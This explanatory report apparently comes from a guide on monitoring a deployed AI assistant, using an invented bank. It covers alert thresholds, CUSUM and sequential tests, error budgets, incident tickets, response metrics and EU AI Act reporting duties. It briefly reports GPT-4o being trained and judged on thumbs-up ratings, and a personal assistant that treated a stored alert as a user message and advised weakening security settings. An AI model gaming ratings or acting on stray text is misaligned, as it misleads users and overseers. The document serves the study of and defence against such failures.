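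Breaking metrics down by version makes a canary release informative, because the old and new versions handle the same day's questions. Breakdowns by customer group reveal faults that barely move the total. If joint accounts make up 2% of requests and their error rate rises from 3% to 13%, the overall rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. But a random sample of 1,000 answers contains about 20 from joint accounts, too few to measure their error rate well. The bank could review another 200 joint-account answers each day and show them separately, so that they don't distort the overall figure.

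Small groups also produce erratic charts. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes a service with 10 requests an hour, where one failure makes the hourly error rate 10%. For such groups, a weekly figure is usually more useful than an hourly one.

### How 50 metrics produce 12 false alarms a day

Each extra breakdown is another comparison that can go wrong by chance. If the bank checks 50 metrics every hour and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the expected number is:

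50 × 24 × 0.01 = 12 false alarms a day

Splitting each metric into 20 groups raises this to 240. Related metrics tend to move together, so many alarms may arrive on some days and none on others, but the average stays the same.

To get one false alarm a week from the original 50 metrics, the bank would have to lower the chance of a false alarm on each check from 1% to about 0.012%. Detecting the same fault with 80% power would then take about twice as much data. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. These methods suit a team that can tolerate some false alarms as long as most alarms are real.

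The base-rate problem affects these alarms as it affects filter flags. If the bank has one real fault a week and detects it, 84 of the week's 85 alarms are false. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that false alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents Microsoft's monitors reported for generative AI services between 2020 and 2024, compared with 3.8% for other cloud services. The AI monitors also missed more, since people reported 38.3% of AI incidents and 13.7% of the others. Nearly half the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of both gaps.

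One monitor in the study opened a high-severity incident when more than 4% of calls failed over 60 minutes. Lowering the threshold or shortening the window would catch faults sooner but raise more false alarms. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes this problem at a company with more than 200 systems, where rigid, over-sensitive thresholds flagged normal fluctuations as faults and overwhelmed engineers with alerts.

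Frequent false alarms lead people to skim or ignore alerts, including real ones. Google estimates that an engineer can respond with real urgency only a few times a day. It advises interrupting someone only for a problem that is urgent, needs human judgement and affects users now or will very soon. The team running Bigtable, a Google storage service, once received so many alerts that it often missed the problems that affected users. It turned off email alerts and temporarily relaxed its response-time target to exclude the slowest quarter of requests, which gave the engineers time to fix the underlying causes.

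Such exceptions can easily become permanent. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting computer intrusions. Maintainers added exclusions, which stop a rule from raising an alert in a particular situation, 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. The study covered security rules rather than AI monitors, but a team monitoring an AI system has the same incentive to silence a noisy alert and little reason to revisit the decision. The bank could give every exclusion an expiry date and an owner. Sidhu and colleagues would also forbid exclusions that hide high-severity alerts or new kinds of anomaly.

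### Tests that accumulate evidence

Repeating an ordinary test every day produces false alarms even for a single metric. At 5% significance, 14 independent daily tests have a 51% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Sequential tests are designed for data that keep arriving. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that they should become central tools for monitoring deployed language models, and links them to a method that E. S. Page published in 1954.

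That method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. An ordinary control chart compares only the latest value with a limit, while a CUSUM chart also uses earlier values, as JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* explains. This makes it better at detecting small, persistent shifts. For the bank's 1,000 daily reviews, the running total is:

*S* today = max(0, *S* yesterday + bad answers today − 35)

The running total changes each day by the number of bad answers minus 35, but never falls below zero. The 35 is halfway between the 30 bad answers expected at baseline and the 40 expected if the bad share rises to 4%, so the total usually falls on a healthy day. Suppose reviewers find 38, 41, 36, 44 and 39 bad answers on five successive days. Starting from zero, the total rises to 3, 9, 10, 19 and then 23, passing the limit of 20 on the fifth day, although no daily count reached 50.

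On average, this test would detect a rise to 4% in about five days, compared with about three weeks under the rule of 50 in a day. If counts varied only by chance, it would raise a false alarm once every few years. Real counts vary more, partly because, as Xie points out, successive interactions with a language model depend on one another. The bank should therefore run the test on several months of past records before relying on the limit of 20.

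CUSUM can also perform badly if its statistical model is wrong. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used it to detect where a model starts making things up within an answer. A CUSUM that learned its scoring from examples raised the alarm within 11 to 13 tokens, counting only the cases it caught. A simpler detector that judged each token separately took 31 tokens at the same false-alarm rate, and a CUSUM that assumed normally distributed data took 41.

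A CUSUM will give a false alarm if it runs long enough. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a stricter standard, under which the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. One way to meet this standard is to treat the test as a series of bets, as *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) does for AI systems after release.

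Imagine that the bank starts with $1 and bets that the bad share is 4% rather than 3%. Each bad answer multiplies its stake by 0.04/0.03, or 1.33, and each good one by 0.96/0.97, or about 0.99. If the true share is 3%, these bets are fair:

0.03 × (0.04/0.03) + 0.97 × (0.96/0.97) = 1

Someone making fair bets with $1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. So if the bank raises an alarm at $20, its chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 5%, however often it checks. A 4% bad share present from the start would trigger the alarm after about two days. But if the assistant had been healthy for a month first, the stake would have shrunk to almost nothing, and recovering would take about another month. CUSUM avoids this delay because its total never falls below zero, but it occasionally gives a false alarm.

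Neither guarantee limits how many faults the bank misses. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) shows how to set a threshold that limits missed detections instead, though a strict limit causes more false alarms. The bank might limit false alarms for answer quality, where a few days' delay is tolerable, and limit misses for disclosures to the wrong person.

### Error budgets and burn rates

A service level objective is a stated target for a metric over a period. Suppose the bank's target is for 99.5% of requests over 30 days to get a timely reply, without an error message, from a correctly working server. At a million requests a day, the error budget, the number of failures the objective permits, is:

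30 × 1,000,000 × 0.005 = 150,000 failures

If every affected request counts as a failure and nothing else goes wrong, a fault affecting 16% of requests causes 160,000 failures a day and uses up the budget in 22.5 hours. A fault affecting 0.8% causes 8,000 a day and takes almost 19 days to use up the budget.

The burn rate is the failure rate divided by the rate that would use up the budget exactly at the end of the period. It is 32 for the larger fault (16% ÷ 0.5%) and 1.6 for the smaller one. Google's recommended starting thresholds are based on how much of the budget a fault uses in a given time. A page interrupts someone immediately, while a ticket (a tracked record of work) can wait until the next working day.

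| Budget used | Burn rate | Failure rate at the bank | 16% fault triggers it after | 0.8% fault triggers it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in an hour: page | 14.4 | 7.2% | 27 minutes | Never |
| 5% in six hours: page | 6 | 3% | 68 minutes | Never |
| 10% in three days: ticket | 1 | 0.5% | 2¼ hours | 45 hours |

These rules are much better than an alert that fires whenever failures over the past ten minutes exceed the objective. Google calculates that such an alert could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its monthly target. Google also recommends checking a second, shorter window (five minutes for the one-hour rule) so that the alert stops soon after the fault does.

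The error-budget arithmetic works only if the bank can recognise each failure. It can count timeouts, but the supplier's misrouted requests would look normal in its logs. The bank can't apply a 99.5% objective to reviewed answer quality, because the usual 3% of bad answers would use up the error budget in five days. A lower objective would help, but quality estimates from 1,000 reviews a day are too noisy for an hourly alert. Severe harm should have no error budget, because the bank has to investigate every severe case anyway.

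### Missing data, convenient metrics and targets

A chart can look healthy because data have stopped arriving. If the bank's app crashes before it can send an error report, the error rate falls. Some charting software repeats the last known value or draws a gap as zero, which looks like a good result on a chart of harmful answers. Each chart should therefore show how many records it is based on and when the latest one arrived, and the bank should set an alert for missing data.

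Partial gaps are harder to notice. Suppose nobody can review the 20% of sampled answers in less common languages, and only 90% of those are acceptable. The dashboard shows that 97% of the other answers are acceptable, but the true figure for all answers is 95.6%. Mixing probes with customer requests can also hide failures. Google warns that successful artificial requests can hide errors that affect only real users.

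The streetlight effect is the habit of looking where it is easiest to see. The bank gets response times automatically for every request, but must pay people to find out whether the assistant wrongly refused a refund. Chen and colleagues found that many monitors for Microsoft's AI services were adapted from tools built for other services, and that users were often the ones to report invalid outputs, which were the main symptom in 14.5% of the high-severity incidents studied.

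Participants in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues said it was often unclear what to monitor, and one said people ignored uncertainty in the measurements. To check whether it is monitoring the right things, the bank could list its past faults and ask which chart would have moved for each one. No service chart would have revealed the stale refund rules.

A useful metric can also lose its value once staff have a reason to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose the assistant passes 5,000 conversations a day to staff at $6 each, and a manager sets a target of 3,000. The team could meet the target by improving the assistant's answers or by moving the "talk to a person" button to a hidden menu. The dashboard would show a saving of $12,000 a day either way. But if hiding the button led 500 customers a day to abandon valid $40 claims,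 they would lose $20,000 a day, which the dashboard would not show.

OpenAI had a related problem when it used thumbs-up ratings both to train GPT-4o and to judge the result. The bank can reduce the risk by having a separate team check a random sample of outcomes, including customers who gave up, and by not tying bonuses to a single metric. A target for false alarms needs the same care, because the easiest way to meet it is to raise the thresholds until real faults go unnoticed too.

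### Should the bank use a single health score?

An executive who oversees 40 systems can't read 50 charts for each. A single score per system makes the systems quick to compare, and agreeing on its weights forces managers to state what matters most. It also requires one test per system instead of 50, which reduces false alarms. A score can also reveal faults that individual charts miss. If ten independent metrics each worsen by one standard deviation, none looks unusual, but their average falls more than three of its own standard deviations below its normal level.

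The main objection to an averaged score is that good results can hide a severe failure. If nine equally weighted metrics score 99 out of 100 and the tenth, safety-filter coverage, drops to zero, the average is still 89. Google describes a similar drawback of combining small services for monitoring, since one of them can fail completely without triggering an alert for the group. Engineers also can't tell from a low score what to repair, and staff can raise the score by improving whichever component is easiest.

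Showing the worst metric instead of the average prevents metrics from cancelling each other out but brings back the false alarms. With 50 independent metrics, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, at least one would be red about 40% of the time even if the assistant were healthy.

The bank could instead base the overall status shown to the executive on five critical measures: availability, acceptable answers, completed unauthorised actions, wrong-person disclosures and monitoring coverage. The status would turn red if any of them crossed its limit, and the screen would show which one. With hourly checks and a 0.1% false-alarm rate for each measure, there would be about one false alarm every eight days. The bank could still use a weighted average to compare systems each quarter, but it shouldn't use one to decide whether to investigate a fault.

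## From alert to ticket to repair

An alert achieves nothing until someone acts on it, and many organisations haven't decided who should act or how. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Participants were also unsure where to report problems with a model's behaviour, as opposed to ordinary security flaws. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published policies of 11 AI developers and found that only about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents.

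An invented incident shows what such a plan involves. At 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, the bank introduced version 58 of its assistant's instructions, which included not keeping customers waiting when two charges match. Hotels often place a temporary hold on a card and later make the real charge. Both appear on the account for a few days, and then the hold disappears. The assistant began to treat these holds as duplicate charges and refund them. The bank normally receives about 833 refund claims an hour and pays 500 of them. It was now paying 600, so every hour about 100 customers who had paid only once received a refund, averaging $120.

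### Events, alerts, incidents, problems and changes

| Term | Meaning | In the refund incident |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Anything the system records | A refund paid at 9:14 |
| Alert | A notice that a metric or event has met a rule set in advance | A notice at 10:05 that the assistant had approved more than 66% of the past hour's claims |
| Incident | An event that has caused harm or failure, or could have, and needs a response | The wrongful refunds that began at 9:00 |
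| Problem | An underlying weakness that allows incidents to happen | The refund service pays without checking whether a charge is only a hold |
| Change | Any alteration to the system, including a repair | The introduction of version 58, and the later return to version 57 |

The bank should open separate tickets for the incident and the problem because they end at different times. The incident ends when the wrongful refunds have stopped and the bank has dealt with the affected customers. The problem remains until engineers rebuild part of the refund service, which may take months. With only one ticket, staff would have to close it while the problem remained or leave it open long after the harm had ended.

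Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD counts only events that led to harm as incidents, while the AI Incident Database also includes near misses. The bank should record near misses because they can reveal failed safeguards. For example, if the last of three safeguards blocks a fraudulent bulk refund, the other two have already failed.

### When an alert should open a ticket

On a Google podcast, an engineer who works on the company's alerting service says that people can consult a dashboard whenever they have a question, but an alert should reach them when something is going wrong and they can do something about it. ontitansshoulder's *Google SRE Book*, a reader's notes on Google's manual, lists pages for urgent work, tickets for work that can wait, and logs for later diagnosis. The bank also needs rules for ambiguous signals and for repeated alerts about the same fault.

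| Response | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open a ticket and page someone | Money, private data or safety is at risk, and the rule has a good record | The refund approval rate passes its limit |
| Add to an open ticket | The alert matches an open ticket's customer group, system version and time window | The number of refunds passes its limit two minutes later |
| Hold for human review | The signal often has a harmless explanation | Disputes about one airline triple |
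| Log only | Nobody would do anything about it | A tool call fails once and succeeds on the retry |

By 10:30 on the Tuesday, the refund fault had produced three alerts and nine customer messages. Without grouping, the bank would have had 12 tickets, and several people might have investigated the same fault separately.

Grouping also affects any count of incidents. *AIDA* (Wenbin Wu, 2026), a registry of AI service outages, began with 5,291 status reports from 17 model suppliers between January 2025 and October 2026. Software grouped the duplicates, leaving 3,085 incidents. It used complete-linkage clustering, which merges two groups only if their least similar members are similar enough. A looser rule could join a chain of reports in which the first and last had nothing in common.

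Grouping too many alerts into one ticket can hide a second fault. If a thief had started exploiting the assistant at 10:15, the extra refunds would have raised the same metric, and staff might have attributed them to the fault in the open ticket. The bank should therefore page the ticket's owner again if the metric gets much worse or a new customer group is affected.

Alerts have to work even when the system they monitor has failed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wei Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. During a nine-hour outage of the assistant's message gateway, a quiet-hours filter suppressed the emergency channel, a check logged a warning without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without confirming that the gateway worked. Wu now sends outage alerts by a route that doesn't depend on the gateway.

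### Evidence on alert fatigue

Alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alerts because too many are unimportant, is older than generative AI. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (2022) examined more than 4 million alerts from over two years at Huawei Cloud to find poor alert designs that slow engineers' diagnosis.

*AlertGuardian*, the study of over-sensitive thresholds at one company, collected nine days of alerts and more than 200,000 alert rules. More than 70% of the systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, or 288,000 a day. Some produced tens of thousands of alerts a day without any failure. In one case, a routine overnight restart triggered a surge every day.

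To filter this noise, the team added an artificial alert that fired every minute and trained a model to find real alerts that regularly occurred alongside it. On data from four services, this reduced the number of alerts by 94.8%. At that rate, a system with 288,000 alerts a day would still have about 15,000. The method may also filter out a long-running fault as noise, since both can trigger an alert every minute for days. The team also used language models to suggest improvements to 1,174 alert rules, but engineers accepted only 375 (32%), so such suggestions still need human review.

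*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the security field, cites measurements from one large organisation where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. It defines the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. This measure is useful for the bank. Its 50 hourly metrics produce 12 false alarms a day, which would take two hours to check at ten minutes each. Splitting each metric into 20 groups would raise this to 240 false alarms and 40 hours of checking. Most of the 240 would go unread, along with any real alerts mixed in with them.

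### Linking the ticket and the chart

The software that opens a ticket should fill in most of its fields. The refund ticket looked like this soon after it opened:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metric identifier | Refund approval rate, fourth version of the formula |
| Threshold crossed | Limit 66%, observed 72% |
| Time window | Tuesday, 9:00 to 10:00 |
| Affected group | Duplicate-charge claims: 83% approved, usually 50% |
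| System version | Instructions 58, in use since 9:00; filter updated at 8:50; model unchanged |
| Trace links | 20 request numbers, open to approved investigators only |
| Severity | 2 |
| Owner | The on-call engineer |
| Deadline | Stop the harm by 12:05 |

The affected group and the system version narrowed the search most, to one kind of claim and two recent changes. Chen and colleagues reproduce a similar ticket that a Microsoft monitor opened automatically. Its title names the failing service and region, and its text includes the metric, the alert rule, a link to a troubleshooting guide and a count of each error message. Engineers learned from one of those messages, without further investigation, that the cause was an application's expired secret keys.

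The owner needs the power to act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that a person can intervene effectively only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it. Otherwise, they are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so. The bank's on-call engineer should therefore be able to pause refunds at 3 a.m. without waiting for a manager's approval.

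The ticket should store the numbers behind the chart as they stood when the alert fired, along with a link to the live version. Records that arrive late may change the 72% to 71%, someone may revise the formula, and the detailed data will eventually expire. An investigator who sees only the revised chart can't judge whether the engineer made a reasonable decision at 10:12.

The chart should also link to the ticket. The bank can shade the period of the fault and label it with the ticket number, next to the line that already marks the repair. Someone who notices the spike six months later can then find the explanation in one click. The shading also shows which hours to leave out of future baselines.

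### Severity and deadlines

| Severity | Definition | Example | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious harm that the bank can't undo | The assistant shows customers other people's account histories | Contain within 30 minutes |
| 2 | Reversible harm to many customers, or losses above $5,000 an hour | Wrongful refunds of $12,000 an hour | Contain within two hours |
| 3 | Reversible harm to a few customers | Wrong branch opening hours | Repair within three working days |
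| 4 | No harm, and little potential for it | A typing error in a greeting | Repair within a month |

The bank should rate a near miss by the harm it could have caused, so a blocked fraudulent bulk refund might be severity 2. It should also keep severity separate from urgency. Microsoft rates incidents from 0 (most critical) to 4. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes an extra level, 2.5, for incidents that are as damaging as level 2 but that staff resolve during business hours. Counting only level 2 incidents will therefore miss some equally harmful ones.

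Low-severity incidents also need deadlines. Chen and colleagues found that these took the longest to resolve in Microsoft's generative AI services, because engineers often left them unattended.

### Stopping the wrongful refunds

| Time on Tuesday | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Version 58 took effect |
| 9:40 | The first customer reported an undeserved refund |
| 10:05 | The approval-rate alert opened a ticket and paged the on-call engineer |
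| 10:12 | The engineer confirmed that the rise was real |
| 10:25 | The engineer stopped automatic refunds for duplicate charges and sent these claims to staff |
| 11:00 | The engineer restored version 57 |
| 11:30 | Automatic refunds resumed after test claims passed |

The engineer contained the fault before finding its cause. At 10:25, either the new instructions or the filter update could have been responsible. Restoring the old instructions would have helped only if the new ones were at fault, but stopping the payments worked in either case. This sent about 300 claims an hour to staff at $6 each, which cost about $1,800 an hour, compared with $12,000 an hour in wrongful refunds.

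Software could have stopped the payments at 10:05, preventing about 33 wrongful refunds worth $4,000 in total. The extra 20 minutes of staff handling would have cost $600, whether or not the alert was real. Automatic containment would therefore save money on average if more than about 15% of these alerts were real. *AIR* (2026) builds detection, containment and recovery into an AI agent's own cycle of steps. In tests on three kinds of agent, it detected over 90% of incidents and remedied more than 95%. Because these results come from experiments, the bank would do well to start with an easily reversed action, such as pausing refunds.

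Conversations that had begun under version 58 still contained its instructions after version 57 was restored, so the engineer kept automatic refunds off in those conversations until they ended.

### Finding the cause and closing the ticket

The engineer opened the 20 linked traces. In eight of them, the account service had marked one of the two charges as "pending", and the assistant had refunded it anyway. Looking first at recent changes to the software around the model was sensible. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analysed 705 failures that users of open-source language models reported, and concluded that most reliability problems came from the surrounding software, its configuration and its deployment rather than from flaws in the models.

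Wei Wu divides the cause of an incident into a trigger, an amplifier that spreads the damage and a concealer that hides it. At the bank, the trigger was the new wording, the amplifier was the refund service, which paid without checking for holds, and the concealer was the release test, which contained no customers with pending charges. Restoring version 57 removed only the trigger, so another edit could easily bring the fault back. In Wei Wu's system, the developer corrected a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automated tool made the same mistake in eight others.

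The bank therefore added 40 invented claims involving hotel holds to its release test. Before relying on them, it ran them against both versions. Version 58 failed 31 and version 57 passed all 40, which showed the new test could detect the fault. Wei Wu recommends deliberately breaking a system to check each new safeguard. Wu had found 67 automated checks that passed for months without running, because the software looked for their code in the wrong place.

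A regression test like this mainly prevents repeats. In Wei Wu's review of 15 incidents, the existing checks could not have fully caught any beforehand, but checks added afterwards would probably stop 13 from recurring. The operator was judging his own system, so the 13 may be optimistic.

The bank also had to work out which customers had received wrongful refunds. On Tuesday it could only estimate that there were about 142, because refunds had run 100 an hour above the normal rate for 85 minutes. A week later, when every hold had either disappeared or become a real charge, it counted 151. Sidhu and colleagues recommend marking such figures in incident reports as known, estimated or unknown, which would prevent anyone from treating Tuesday's 142 as final.

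The 151 refunds came to about $18,000. The bank could write off the money or take it back, but it shouldn't debit anyone without warning. Its message to customers should explain the mistake, give the amount and the date of any debit, and say how to object. Some incidents also have a legal deadline for notifying a regulator, so the ticket needs a field for the decision on whether to notify.

A normal approval rate alone could not show the bank that the repair had worked, because a new fault that wrongly refused refunds could have offset the old one. Reviewers therefore checked 300 duplicate-charge refunds paid after 11:30 and found that none were for holds. By the rule of three, the true share of refunds paid for holds was probably below 1%, compared with about 40% during the fault.

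Waiting before closing a ticket is also worthwhile. The public record of Anthropic's 2025 quality incident has stages called "investigating", "monitoring" and "resolved". On 9 September, the company listed a bug in two models as resolved, and three days later it added that the bug had also affected a third model. It then kept the incident in the monitoring stage for five days before closing it.

The bank closed its incident ticket after it had seen a week of normal results, written to the affected customers and added the new test to every release. The problem ticket stayed open, and its assigned engineer had six weeks to make the refund service reject holds.

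### Complaints in the same queue

Each complaint in the bank's app includes the request's identification number, so software can add the topic, time and system version and group the complaint with alerts about the same fault. The bank can't open a ticket for every complaint, because checking 3,000 negative ratings a day at two minutes each would take 100 hours. It could log single ratings and send written complaints to a reviewer when three similar ones arrive within an hour. A customer's report of seeing someone else's account should trigger a page immediately.

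People rarely complain about receiving too much money, and the nine messages about undeserved refunds came from about 6% of the customers affected. If version 58 had wrongly refused refunds instead, complaints might well have exposed the fault before the alert did.

Reports from people deserve at least as much attention as automated ones. In Chen and colleagues' data, 6.6% of the generative AI incidents that people reported were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those that monitors reported. But incidents reported by people were more often sent to the wrong team (14.3% needed reassignment, compared with 9.3%) and took longer to resolve. Monitors' alerts often include diagnostic data and a link to a guide, so adding the same information to people's reports should reduce the gap.

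### Keeping private traces out of tickets

Hundreds of bank employees, including engineers, managers and call-centre staff, may be able to read a ticket, so it should contain only request numbers and links, while the traces and the full text of complaints stay in the restricted store. The engineer can explain the fault to readers without access to that store by attaching an invented example, such as a customer with a $150 hotel hold and a $150 charge. Software should also scan comments for personal data, because people paste it into tickets when they are in a hurry.

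Restricted access slows diagnosis by both people and software. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) followed Claude Code as it diagnosed faults in a live messaging system at a large technology company. In all five incidents caused by operations running at the same time, the agent lacked access to something it needed. The bank can reduce delays by approving access in advance. For example, the owner of a severity 1 or 2 ticket could have access to its linked traces for eight hours.

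Tickets and alerts should also stay out of any documents that the assistant can retrieve. Wei Wu's system saved an alert in the chat history as if it were an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the assistant responded to the alert and told him to change his computer's security settings.

### Studies of incidents in AI services

| Study | Incidents studied | Share that monitors did not detect first |
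|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Hundreds of thousands in Microsoft's generative AI services, June 2020 to February 2024 | 38.3% |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 high-severity incidents in a model-serving system, April to June 2025 | 26% |
| Wei Wu | 22 silent failures in one personal assistant, April to June 2026 | About 70% |

The differences largely reflect which incidents each study included. Of the 156 incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, 74% produced a standard server error, which software can easily count. Wei Wu included only failures during which every automated indicator looked normal. The bank should expect monitors to detect most outages but far fewer wrong answers.

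The studies also show that engineers often restore a service without repairing the cause. Among the severe generative AI incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in depth, software bugs caused 21.5%, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code. They used improvised fixes in 22.4% and returned to an earlier version in 15.2%, while 19.7% ended without intervention. In Ranganathan and colleagues' study, staff only watched 48% of the incidents, and 28% needed an urgent code or configuration fix. Restoring service first is usually right, but it leaves many underlying problems that nobody will fix unless each has its own ticket.

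Generative AI incidents also took longer to resolve than others. Chen and colleagues give an average of 1.12 units of time, compared with 0.65 for Microsoft's other cloud services, but the company did not let them publish the actual durations. Ranganathan and colleagues report that a quarter of their incidents took more than about 32 hours to bring under control in April 2025, and more than about 49 hours in May. They attribute the rise to manual work. Both studies come from the same company, so other providers' figures could be quite different.

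### Response metrics and how staff can game them

| Metric | Definition | In the refund incident | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Start of the fault to recognition by the people responsible | 72 minutes | Record the start as the time of the first alert |
| Time to contain | Start of the fault to the end of new harm | 85 minutes | Start the clock at detection, which gives 13 minutes |
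| Recurrence | Incidents that share a cause with one closed in the past 90 days ÷ all incidents | Not a recurrence | Describe each cause so narrowly that none match |
| Reopened tickets | Tickets reopened within 30 days ÷ tickets closed | Not reopened | Open a new ticket for the same fault, or delay closing the old one |

If managers look only at severity levels 1 and 2, staff can also improve all four figures by giving a serious incident a lower rating. The bank can limit this by taking start times from the change record and traces, and by having someone outside the team review a sample of severity ratings and stated causes. Software can search for new tickets with the same metric and customer group as a recently closed one, whatever cause staff recorded.

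Average recovery times can mislead even when everyone reports them honestly. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, by Davidovič, uses simulated incidents to show that mean recovery time is a poor basis for decisions or for tracking trends. Slides published by USENIX, a computing association, reproduce data from three companies with 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents, in which a few incidents lasted far longer than the rest. Suppose the bank takes one hour to contain each of nine incidents and 100 hours to contain a tenth, for an average of 10.9 hours. The next quarter, it takes two hours to contain each of ten incidents. The average has fallen by more than 80%, although the typical response takes twice as long.

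de Vesine and Luck, two engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, warn that these averages and raw incident counts also create perverse incentives. The silent failures that Wei Wu studied lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. If a team at the bank searches its old logs and discovers a 60-day fault, its average time to detect gets much worse, while a team that never looks keeps a good record.

The bank has few enough severity 1 and 2 incidents to list each one with its times, its cause and the harm done before containment, such as the 151 wrongful refunds. It should list faults found by deliberate searching separately, so that nobody is penalised for looking. For lower severities, the median time and the number of overdue tickets are more informative than the mean.

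## Legal duties to monitor systems and report incidents

A duty to monitor requires an organisation to keep watching a system whether or not anything goes wrong, while a duty to report requires it to tell an outside authority by a deadline after something goes wrong. The EU's AI Act contains both duties, and a July 2026 regulation called the AI Omnibus amended them. In the United States, federal policy requires government agencies to monitor their AI systems, while a few states require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents.

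### Providers and deployers

Under the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority. The bank built its assistant around a rented model, so it would be both provider and deployer of the assistant, and its supplier would be the provider of the model. If the bank had bought a finished assistant, the vendor would be the provider and the bank would be only the deployer.

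The Act's main monitoring and reporting duties apply to providers of high-risk systems. High-risk systems include safety components of certain products (Annex I) and systems for listed uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services (Annex III). An assistant that answers questions and pays refunds probably isn't high-risk, but a tool that scores loan applicants would be.

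Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties under Article 26. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities.

### What Articles 72 and 73 require

Article 72 of the AI Act, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to collect, document and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, and the data must let them judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The Act defines the purpose of this monitoring as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, so a dashboard would do little to meet this duty unless someone reviewed it. Article 72 sets no metrics, sample sizes or checking intervals, and requires only that the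 monitoring be proportionate to the technology and the risk.

Providers must also write a monitoring plan. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, so providers will have more freedom over the plan's form. For a credit-scoring tool, a bank can build the required elements into the monitoring it already does under EU financial law, if the protection is equivalent.

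Article 73 covers reporting. The Act counts an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving it, as serious if it causes at least one of four harms, directly or indirectly:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

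The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The deadline is 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet know enough can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

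The third kind of harm is the hardest to recognise. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Commission's draft guidance limits it to significant, large-scale interference with rights in the EU Charter. One example is credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions. Under Article 73, providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only this kind of harm.

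Reports normally go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. If the AI system is directly tied to a bank's financial services, they usually go to that country's financial supervisor. The Commission's AI Office receives the reports instead when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. Exceptions to this include many financial systems. Under the official text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, deployers that are not part of the provider's group remain under national supervision.

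### When the duties begin

Published timelines appear to give different start dates. A European Commission page written before the Omnibus gives August 2026 for Article 73, while Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 for obligations on Annex III systems.

In the amended text, Article 113 applies the Act generally from 2 August 2026 and postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for high-risk systems. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they formally took effect on that date. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly on or after that date.

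| Duty | Formal start | When it can first bind a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 72 and 73, Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 72 and 73, Annex I products | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 55, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market at the formal start |

The provider of a credit-scoring tool launched in November 2027 would therefore have neither duty until the tool's design changed significantly. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. This seems the most natural reading of the text, but the Commission could interpret it differently in its final guidance on Article 73. That guidance had not been published when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* described the changes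 made by the Omnibus.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but the Article does not set a reporting deadline in days.

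Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these providers for intentional or negligent breaches. The maximum is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

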